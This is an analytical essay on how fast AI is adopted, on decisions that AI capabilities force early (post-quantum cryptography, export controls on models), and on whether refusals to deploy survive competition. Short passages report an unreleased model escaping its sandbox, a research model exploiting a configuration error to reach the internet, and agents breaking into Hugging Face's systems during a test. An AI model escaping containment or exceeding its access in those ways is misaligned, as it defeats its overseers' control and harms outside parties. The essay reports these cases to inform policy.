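Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, a modest gain compared with predictions of a century of progress in a decade.

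Spending has grown much faster. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they were using AI. The payment data come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers are not a random sample of firms. Anthropic's securities filing shows revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier. Revenue reflects how heavily customers use AI, which a count of users does not. OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, announced in September, include people who ask only one question. However, a small number of software companies could account for much of Anthropic's revenue.

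AI companies can also study their users' conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by type of task, which shows what people use the model for without relying on their memories. But researchers who classify such logs typically don't know the user's occupation, as Equitable Growth points out, and the logs contain nothing about people who don't use the product.

Together these measures support Narayanan and Kapoor's description of the present, in which access to AI has spread within a few years but people still use it in only about one work hour in twenty. The measures give much weaker support to the forecast that serious use will take decades, because the share of hours is still so small that very different growth paths would look alike at this stage.

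### Mathematics, medicine and driverless cars

Economy-wide averages also hide how quickly AI can change a single field. In *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

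Mathematics has few of the obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere. Another mathematician or a computer can check a proof, and a wrong proof injures nobody. Once the proof is published, anyone can use it without a licence or new equipment. Very few people need to adopt AI to affect the whole field, because one team with a strong model can settle a problem that a student has spent three years on.

The survey measures what young mathematicians expect, though, not how many of them universities had replaced with machines, and those most worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Their prospects changed because of what AI could do, before most departments had changed how they hired or taught. A student choosing a career, or a department deciding how many doctoral students to admit, may have to respond within months of AI gaining a new capability.

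AI has also done very well in tests of medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study in which the company's diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

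Clinics have adopted AI mostly for purposes other than diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, but their uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Diagnostic systems have become much stronger since then. Still, radiologists have not become obsolete on the schedule Hinton predicted in 2016. Bick and colleagues' survey found no AI use at all for some tasks, including assisting with medical procedures and collecting specimens from patients.

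Kent Applied reports that 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses were using AI by early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, so reluctance to buy AI doesn't fully explain the delay. Lags can vary as much within a field as between fields. The same clinic can adopt a note-taking tool this month and wait many years before it lets a model diagnose patients alone. Societies therefore need to decide about the privacy of recorded consultations now, but may not have to decide about diagnosis without doctors for a long time.

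Driverless cars have the longest history of the three. They took more than two decades to develop, and for most of that time they could not drive safely without a person. In the model, those years count toward *c*, the date the capability arrives, and not toward the adoption lag. The lag began only when the cars could drive safely on their own, and it has not ended.

Waymo's robotaxis now have a strong safety record on the roads where they operate. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. But on 11 November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding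 back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

An average over millions of miles couldn't show whether the cars would behave properly when a police officer was trying to control a rare situation. Regulators may care about such situations as much as the average, because every car running the same software could make the same mistake. The ban also shows that adoption can go backwards, since a service with half a million passengers a week can lose access to some roads overnight.

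These cases fit the model's assumption that lags differ widely. In mathematics, people started to reconsider their careers within months. In medicine, the lag depends on the task, and in driving, it depends on the type of road and the state. If AI progress became ten times faster tomorrow and nothing else changed, the resulting decisions would still be spread over more than a few years.

### Whether AI shortens its own lag

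Adoption might well become faster, because AI could help people adopt AI. Much of the delay in using a new tool comes from work done mostly at a computer. Someone has to connect the tool to old databases, write down what experienced staff know, train everyone else and check the results. An AI agent that can use ordinary software as a person does also needs less special integration. If AI did most of this work, a firm that would have needed three years to reorganise might need one.

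OpenAI has already shortened one adoption lag by redesigning its product. Almost a year after it added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, use rose dramatically when GPT-5 arrived with a switch that chose the model automatically. Users no longer had to learn that a better option existed or decide when to use it. OpenAI could do this because the users were already in its product and the change required little of them. It couldn't have moved hospitals to a new way of treating patients by updating its product.

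Narayanan and Kapoor argue that instant release removes just one step in adoption and probably speeds up the whole process only slightly. They also note that OpenAI sends its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This is evidence that companies are trying to shorten the lag and that in 2025 they still needed skilled people to do it.

Evidence on how workers learn is mixed too. Equitable Growth reports that people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their work tasks, and it attributes this largely to learning from experience. If so, today's beginners will use it for more tasks as they gain practice, but that practice still takes months, even with a tool that can explain how to use it. Some of the difference may also arise because people who like new tools start earlier and use them for more things.

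Scientists may be adopting generative AI faster than most workers. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, estimate that it assisted 3.9% of work hours in scientific occupations in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1% a year later. The estimates fluctuate, however, and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 was 12.7%. If the rise is real, it could lead to earlier inventions and shorten the time laboratories take to use them.

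The overall figures don't yet show AI speeding up its own adoption. The share of American firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to Allen. The Census Bureau then asked a broader question, and on that measure the share grew by about 42% in the eleven months to October 2026. The change in wording makes these rates hard to compare, and percentage growth normally slows as a technology spreads. A better test would measure how long each new AI capability takes to reach, say, 5% of the work hours in which it could help. If that time kept falling from one capability to the next even in occupations where people now use AI little, AI would probably be speeding up its own adoption.

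Measuring how much work people hand over completely would also help. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026 and found that about one in five delegate work to AI. A worker who delegates a report may count fewer AI-assisted hours than one who writes it slowly with a chatbot. As agents improve, the AI-assisted share of hours could stay flat while AI does more of the work, so researchers would need to count finished tasks as well.

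Even clear evidence of shorter adoption lags would not show whether decisions will crowd together. Suppose that inventions arrive evenly over ten years, that half take ten years to spread and half take twenty, and that society makes decisions about each invention once it has spread. The decision dates then have a standard deviation of 5.8 years. If AI cuts the shorter lag to one year and leaves the longer one alone, average adoption is faster, but the standard deviation rises to 9.9 years because the two groups of decisions are now further apart.

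If AI instead cuts the longer lag from twenty years to ten, every invention takes the same time to spread. The standard deviation falls to 2.9 years, and the decisions come as close together as the inventions. So the pace of the slowest sectors matters most, where people have to wait for a patient's five-year results or a regulator's permission. AI can shorten such waits only if governments accept new kinds of evidence, as Kapoor and colleagues want them to do in medicine. As such reforms succeed in more fields, governments can rely less on slow adoption to spread out their decisions.

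## Decisions forced before a technology is widely used

Slow adoption gives governments more time only for decisions they don't face until an invention is widely used. A few early users are enough to force other decisions sooner. This is the central argument of *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from AI Futures, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the most aggressive users will determine the pace.

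### Who has to adopt AI for it to matter

A doctor can open a chatbot without the meetings, contract, software integration and training that a hospital needed to adopt a tool for predicting sepsis. AI Futures cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, far more than the share in the American Medical Association's survey who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both findings may be right, since clinical decisions include much more than diagnosis, but we can infer little from the 76% figure about how often doctors let AI change a patient's treatment.

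AI Futures also argues that hours of use may be a poor measure of importance. In April 2025 the US government announced tariffs at rates that made little economic sense but resembled the output of four popular AI models when people asked them for a tariff policy. The government denies that AI chose the rates. But if an official had asked a chatbot, one session would have been enough to affect trade with most of the world, and that session would barely have shown up in a survey of work hours.

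The argument depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI Futures accepts that factories face more obstacles, since they may need robots and new equipment. In the joint essay for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* side also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that most industries will hand over tasks to AI gradually until strong AGI arrives. The two sides therefore disagree less about the ordinary economy than about whether it has to change before AI can have drastic effects.

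### AI companies

AI companies can use their own models before releasing them, and their staff are unusually skilled at using them. AI Futures expects this internal use to drive an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence could remove other obstacles to adoption, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

Companies have adopted AI as quickly as AI Futures expected. In 2025 the group could cite Microsoft's chief executive saying that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The automation of research is further behind. METR found signs that AI assistance was speeding up progress at Anthropic, but AI agents fell far short of humans at inventing a training technique in a test by Epoch AI.

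Both sides agreed in Asterisk that progress won't speed up dramatically while people still have to do part of AI research. They disagree about what happens when AI can do all of it. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect obstacles outside the system to prevent superintelligence, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

There is good evidence that AI companies adopt AI quickly, but much less evidence that this will cause an intelligence explosion. Even without one, a company can force decisions on everyone else if its unreleased models discover something dangerous.

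### Governments

Frequent use of AI by government staff is weak evidence that AI affects what governments decide. AI Futures cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But an official who uses a chatbot every day to tidy up emails may still, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted, lack easy access to the best models for sensitive work.

AI companies' releases can also force governments to act before they have adopted much AI themselves. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company had launched Claude Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and stated that it created no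 licensing requirement. But a Lawfare analysis in October described the result as a licensing system in practice.

The Commerce Department could act within days because it used powers it already had. The decision was also easy to reverse because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled, and the models returned on 1 July. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, no order can recall the downloaded copies, so a government that wants to keep such a model out of circulation has to decide before the release.

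It is harder to tell whether the government had to move so fast in June. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't know what it would have lost by waiting a month.

### Armed forces

Armed forces keep much of their use of AI secret. In 2025 AI Futures pointed to $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department had just signed with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The group had written a scenario in which such contracts did not begin until late 2026.

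These contracts show that the Pentagon wants AI, but not that it fights differently. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on its cost and how much they must reorganise to use it. For example, Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but its admirals treated it mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies did more to build new tactics around carriers.

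If Horowitz is right, armed forces will probably be quick to adopt AI that sorts satellite images, because it doesn't change the chain of command. They will probably be slower to adopt swarms of autonomous drones, which could make pilots' skills less valuable and change who gives orders in battle.

The Pentagon is now trying to unite its drone programmes under an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported on in December 2026. The memo, dated 30 November, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A separate command is one way around the resistance Horowitz describes, because its officers would have no older weapon to defend. Ten months may be enough to appoint a commander and open a headquarters but not to retrain a force, so even if the Pentagon meets its date, it may take many more years to change how it fights.

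The planners will probably have to settle some questions before then, such as who in the new command may authorise an attack. Politicians could change these arrangements later, but that would be harder once officers had trained under them. Other countries may also be unable to wait for the Pentagon. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, during a war. A country whose rival adopts new weapons this quickly would have to prepare its defences even if most armed forces adopted them slowly.

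### The weaknesses in widely used cryptography

The clearest case of a decision forced before a technology is widely used is the replacement of public-key cryptography, which websites, banks and armies use to agree on secret keys and sign messages. Most of them rely on RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or on elliptic curves, which use a different mathematical problem. A large enough quantum computer could break both. Nobody has built one, but in December 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to propose replacements, and it published the first post-quantum standards in 2024. The new algorithms run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers.

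AI then began to find weaknesses in cryptography by itself. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

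On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, with results found by an internal research version of Claude. One paper described a better way for a quantum computer to attack two of the standards, while the other three supported the security of lattice-based encryption. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the new attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

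Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's secrets and intercepts those of other countries, urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies disclosed that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry to upgrade quickly. Eight large technology companies supported the agencies in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

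It was unclear whether the warning was about the lattice papers until 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that it was not. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned other algorithms now in use. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the findings had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. It adds that Bitcoin fell by about 15% in a day, to around $51,000. There was no public evidence that anyone could use the findings to steal bitcoins.

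On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly but withheld their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies moved their deadline for migrating their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems.

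Neither company named the algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects clues from people who may or may not have inside information. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be a way to attack widely used 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve was broken. But cryptographers often call a code broken when an attack is faster than its designers thought possible, even if the attack is still too slow to use.

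By 6 December the US government was also deciding whether AI companies should do this kind of cryptography research at all. The NSA was considering sweeping restrictions, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Soghoian, summarising a Reuters report, writes that the agency had already shut down the companies' research and proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Anthropic and OpenAI favour continued research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

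When all these decisions had to be made, only researchers at two companies and the officials they had told were known to have the capability. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery.

### When a response is already late

Organisations had to start replacing their cryptography before criminals could break it because spies can store encrypted messages until they are able to read them. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the agency's warning that adversaries are already doing this. The mathematician Michele Mosca, writing about quantum computers, expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years it takes to move to new cryptography, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old kind. Action is already late if

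$$x + y > z$$

Suppose a health service sends records that must stay secret for 10 years. It needs 5 years to migrate to new cryptography, and an attacker will be able to break its current cryptography in 12 years. If it starts now, it will keep sending records under the old system until year 5. An attacker who copies a record that year can read it in year 12, although it should stay secret until year 15. To protect every record, the service would have to finish migrating by year 2, so it should have started 3 years ago.

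The service can shorten only *y*, because *x* depends on the data and *z* depends on what attackers can do. If AI brings the break forward from 12 years away to 7, the service is 8 years late instead of 3. Even if the service migrated overnight, a spy who copied a record today could read it 3 years before it stopped being sensitive.

Digital signatures usually allow more time, because an attacker gains little by forging a signature on a message that someone has already received and checked. For signatures, *x* is close to zero, and migration only has to finish before attackers can forge new ones. The US executive order of June 2026 also sets a later deadline for signatures. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum cryptography for keys by 2030 and for signatures by 2031.

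It is hard to know *z* because a government that could break a widely used code would have good reason to hide it. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Organisations therefore have to migrate based on an estimate, because by the time they see proof of a successful attack, it may be too late to protect much of their data.

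In the earlier model of adoption, a decision fell due at *c* + *L*, the date a capability arrives plus its adoption lag. Under Mosca's inequality, the adoption lag no longer matters. The decision falls due at *c* − (*x* + *y*), the date the capability arrives minus both the lead time (the time it takes to carry out a response) and the years for which the data must stay secret.

When defences take a long time to build, a government may have to make several decisions at once, even if the technologies arrive years apart. Suppose three dangerous capabilities will arrive in 4, 8 and 12 years, and the defence against each takes 15 years to build. To have the defences ready in time, the government needed to start building them 11, 7 and 3 years ago. If it learns about all three capabilities today, it has to make all three decisions now. Fast AI progress would make this more common, because it would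 bring dangerous capabilities sooner and might not shorten the time needed to build defences.

### The interval before wide access

Defenders usually get some time after a capability first appears. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of performance, so more people can afford it. But the same improvements let the richest developers reach a higher level with the money they have. These developers will therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, and can warn others and help build defences before the capabilities spread.

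Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, called the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer" in 2025. She thinks trying to stop the spread is usually the wrong way to prevent misuse, because the capability will become cheap anyway. She would rather use the interval to make society harder to attack.

A new AI capability may become widely available soon after it first appears. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were, on average, about three months behind the best models of any kind. Earlier that year it had found that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months before. Both estimates are based on general benchmarks, and a rare skill such as finding flaws in cryptography could take longer to spread. Defenders also gain time if a company discovers a capability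 in an unreleased model and warns them.

Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies publicly warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, because sophisticated hacking was getting cheaper.

For cryptography, the interval could end much more suddenly. Finding a new attack may take an exceptional model, but once someone has written the attack down, others may be able to use it without AI. A stolen document could spread the capability faster than any open-weight model. This is a good reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their methods, but the companies can't prevent another laboratory from making the same discovery.

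Migration takes years in most organisations. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that from 1 January 2027 new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Existing systems have later deadlines:

| Organisation | Target for migration | Effect of the December discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Moved forward from several years away |
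| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | 2027 | Moved forward from 2029 |
| Google | 2029 | Set before the discoveries became public |
| UK organisations, highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Unchanged |
| US federal agencies, most important systems | 2030 for keys, 2031 for signatures | Set before the discoveries became public |

Matishak and Martin report that the US order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish migrating, but Otto gives 2030 as the deadline for the whole transition. NIST (2026) has urged organisations to speed up "aggressively", and Soghoian says the agency will soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms.

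Anthropic and OpenAI might finish before others have equally capable models. An organisation with a 2030 deadline probably won't if others catch up within a year. It relies for protection on the work that NIST and others started years before AI found the weaknesses.

### Narrow decisions by prepared organisations

Someone who expects AI to change society slowly could accept all this and still deny that societies must make their big decisions quickly. In December 2026 the urgent decision was when to replace some algorithms. The NSA, NIST and the technology companies employ people whose job is to make such decisions, and already had a replacement ready. No parliament had to debate it, and most people won't need to do anything. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the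 better protection without asking for it.

The organisations had also made the main decision long before. Whitehouse's agency did not change its timetable after the discovery, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were mandatory. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official whom Soghoian quotes, described the upgrade as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

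This is a good reason not to treat the episode as proof that societies have no time to deliberate, but preparation worked partly by luck. NIST had started looking for replacements because of quantum computers, and the replacements happened to rely on mathematics without the weaknesses that AI found. The November lattice papers are a reminder that the next discovery could affect the replacements too. NIST has chosen backups that use other mathematics, but organisations would have to migrate again to use them. Otto quotes a security executive who wants organisations to prepare by recording where they use cryptography and planning how to replace it without disrupting their business. Such preparation would help whichever algorithm failed.

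Some systems also have nobody in charge of replacing their cryptography. Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve signatures, and no company or agency can order its users to switch. Developers, network operators and coin owners would have to agree on new software, and owners would then have to move their coins to new addresses. A group like this may need most of its lead time just to reach a decision.

The reply also works less well for the other decisions forced that week and in June. The Commerce Department withdrew two publicly used models without a new law. The NSA reportedly halted a field of research before most cryptographers knew what the companies had found. In both cases, a few officials had to choose quickly, using powers and secret information they already had, but society as a whole did not. If AI forces more decisions of this kind, legislatures may have to decide in advance which ones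 officials can make alone and how soon someone else must review those decisions.

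## Whether refusal to deploy holds under competition

Officials can take a model off the market within days, as the US Commerce Department did with an Anthropic model in June 2026. Keeping it off is harder when a rival sells something similar. Countries that gave up human cloning or supersonic flight over land lost little competitive advantage, but companies and armed forces are competing to use AI.

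### How free choices add up to adoption

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe explains how people can be free to decline a technology and still have little control over whether it spreads. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term as an accusation, because historians who study a technology closely usually find people who could have chosen differently.

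Dafoe thinks both views can be right at different scales. Over a few years, a single firm or ministry has real choices. Over decades, states and firms that decline a useful technology either adopt it eventually or lose wars or customers to those that did. The system as a whole ends up using the technology, even though no individual state or firm was forced to adopt it. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

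Japan's restrictions on guns held until it faced foreign military competition. After its civil wars ended in the early 1600s, the shoguns limited gun-making to licensed smiths, and no foreign army challenged the country for two centuries. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1868 Japanese armies were fighting each other with imported rifles.

The pressure to adopt a technology is strong only when it gives a large advantage and rivals are close. A company with a two-year lead can hold back a product for a year and still be first. The pressure is also weaker when rivals can check on each other, because two states that can each see the other refusing have less reason to adopt out of fear.

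A small model shows how the size of the advantage and the difficulty of checking work together. Suppose two developers agree not to deploy a dangerous system. If both keep the agreement, each is better off by *B* than if both had deployed. A developer that deploys in secret while the other holds back gains *G*. If the other finds out in time, it deploys too, and the cheat gains nothing. With *p* as the chance of being found out, cheating brings (1 − *p*)*G* on average, so keeping the agreement pays if

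$$p > 1 - \frac{B}{G}$$

If secret deployment is worth twice as much as mutual restraint, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats. If it is worth ten times as much, they have to catch more than nine in ten. If it is worth less than mutual restraint, inspectors are unnecessary. Fining or imprisoning cheats would lower the share that inspectors have to catch.

The number of parties matters too. If each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 59% for five parties and 12% for twenty.

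### AI systems that companies and governments held back

The AI industry has a short record of refusals, and all the best-known ones have ended.

| What was held back | From | Until | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and others had built similar models |
| Google's chatbot | January 2020 | 21 March 2023 | OpenAI had released ChatGPT |
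| ChatGPT in Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | OpenAI met most of the regulator's demands |
| Anthropic's Mythos class of models | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | Anthropic added safeguards |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | About 20 September 2026 | 1 October 2026 | OpenAI tightened its security |

GPT-2 could continue a prompt as a passable news story, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news and spam. It therefore first published a version about a twelfth of the full size, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. In August, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy, made with about $50,000 worth of computing, so by then a small team could make what OpenAI was withholding. But OpenAI had always meant to release the model in stages, so the end of the restriction doesn't count as a failure.

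Google's case fits Dafoe's mechanism best. The company described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but kept it private. It showed a successor, LaMDA, in 2021 but let the public try only limited versions. Executives feared that false answers would damage a company people trusted for facts. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Google opened Bard to the public in America and Britain less than four months later. Even here, fear of losing customers may not fully explain the change. ChatGPT also showed that millions of people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, so the risk to Google's reputation was smaller than the company had thought.

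Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for people who didn't want their data used in training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Judging by searches and network data, the use of tools to get around internet restrictions rose. The authority got its changes, but it probably didn't keep determined users off ChatGPT for long.

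Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model was very good at hacking. Two months later, it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with some requests passed to a weaker model. So Anthropic released the general capability while still refusing some uses of it. The company gave safety reasons for its timing, but outsiders can't tell how much its rivals' progress mattered.

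OpenAI's pauses were temporary refusals to develop. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test a model. Training had evidently restarted by September, when OpenAI paused it again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the second pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That pause lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026). OpenAI has since said it had "a real competitive cost". No outsider has measured that effect, and OpenAI was arguing at the time for rules that would also bind its rivals.

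### What so few cases can show

The table has too few cases to prove that refusal never lasts. It lists four refusals to deploy an AI system, not counting the training pause, which stopped development rather than deployment. Even if half of all such refusals lasted for good, four picked at random would all end about one time in sixteen.

These four cases aren't a random sample either, because we know about them only through company announcements or journalists. A company that builds a model, dislikes what it sees and deletes it may leave no public trace. But even a refusal that lasts can fail to keep a capability from the public. In January 2023 Microsoft described VALL-E, which could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording, but published neither the model nor its code. Within weeks a start-up called ElevenLabs had opened a voice-cloning tool to the public.

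The cases show that a leading developer can hold a system back on its own for weeks or months and remain a leading developer. They provide much less evidence about a refusal lasting years. Only Google tried that with a general-purpose product, and it gave up when a rival launched. The cases also don't show what a company would do if it expected its rival to reach superintelligence first, because no company has yet been in that position.

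### Bans on particular uses

The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, began to apply on 2 December 2026 and has no planned end. The ban adds to a list of prohibited uses that has applied since February 2025 and includes social scoring and most software for reading employees' emotions.

Some people will break the new ban, since anyone with a decent graphics card can run an open-weight image model at home. But they put no pressure on anyone else to do the same. A software company in Lyon doesn't lose customers to one in Seoul for lacking a tool that makes fake nude images of strangers. In the model, *G* is close to zero for everyone except the sellers of the apps, so the ban can hold despite a good deal of cheating, although the cheating still harms its victims.

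The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators therefore banned uses that would give rivals little advantage, and left out the field where a country has most to fear from being the only one to refuse a technology. If the bans succeed, that will be only weak evidence that states could give up autonomous weapons.

### The turn towards collective refusal

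If refusing alone costs too much, the obvious remedy is for rivals to refuse together. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to ask for this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting a slower pace. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Hundreds of agents worked together over an extended period, according to the computer scientist Diyi Yang in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*

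Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei notes that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally treats rivals who agree to hold back their products as a cartel.

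*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) sums up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so a company that broke its terms would risk embarrassment rather than a legal penalty.

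### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI made a more specific proposal in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, adopted the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

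Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

A model predicts text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

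$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The quantity inside the brackets is the loss, which developers reduce during pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training.

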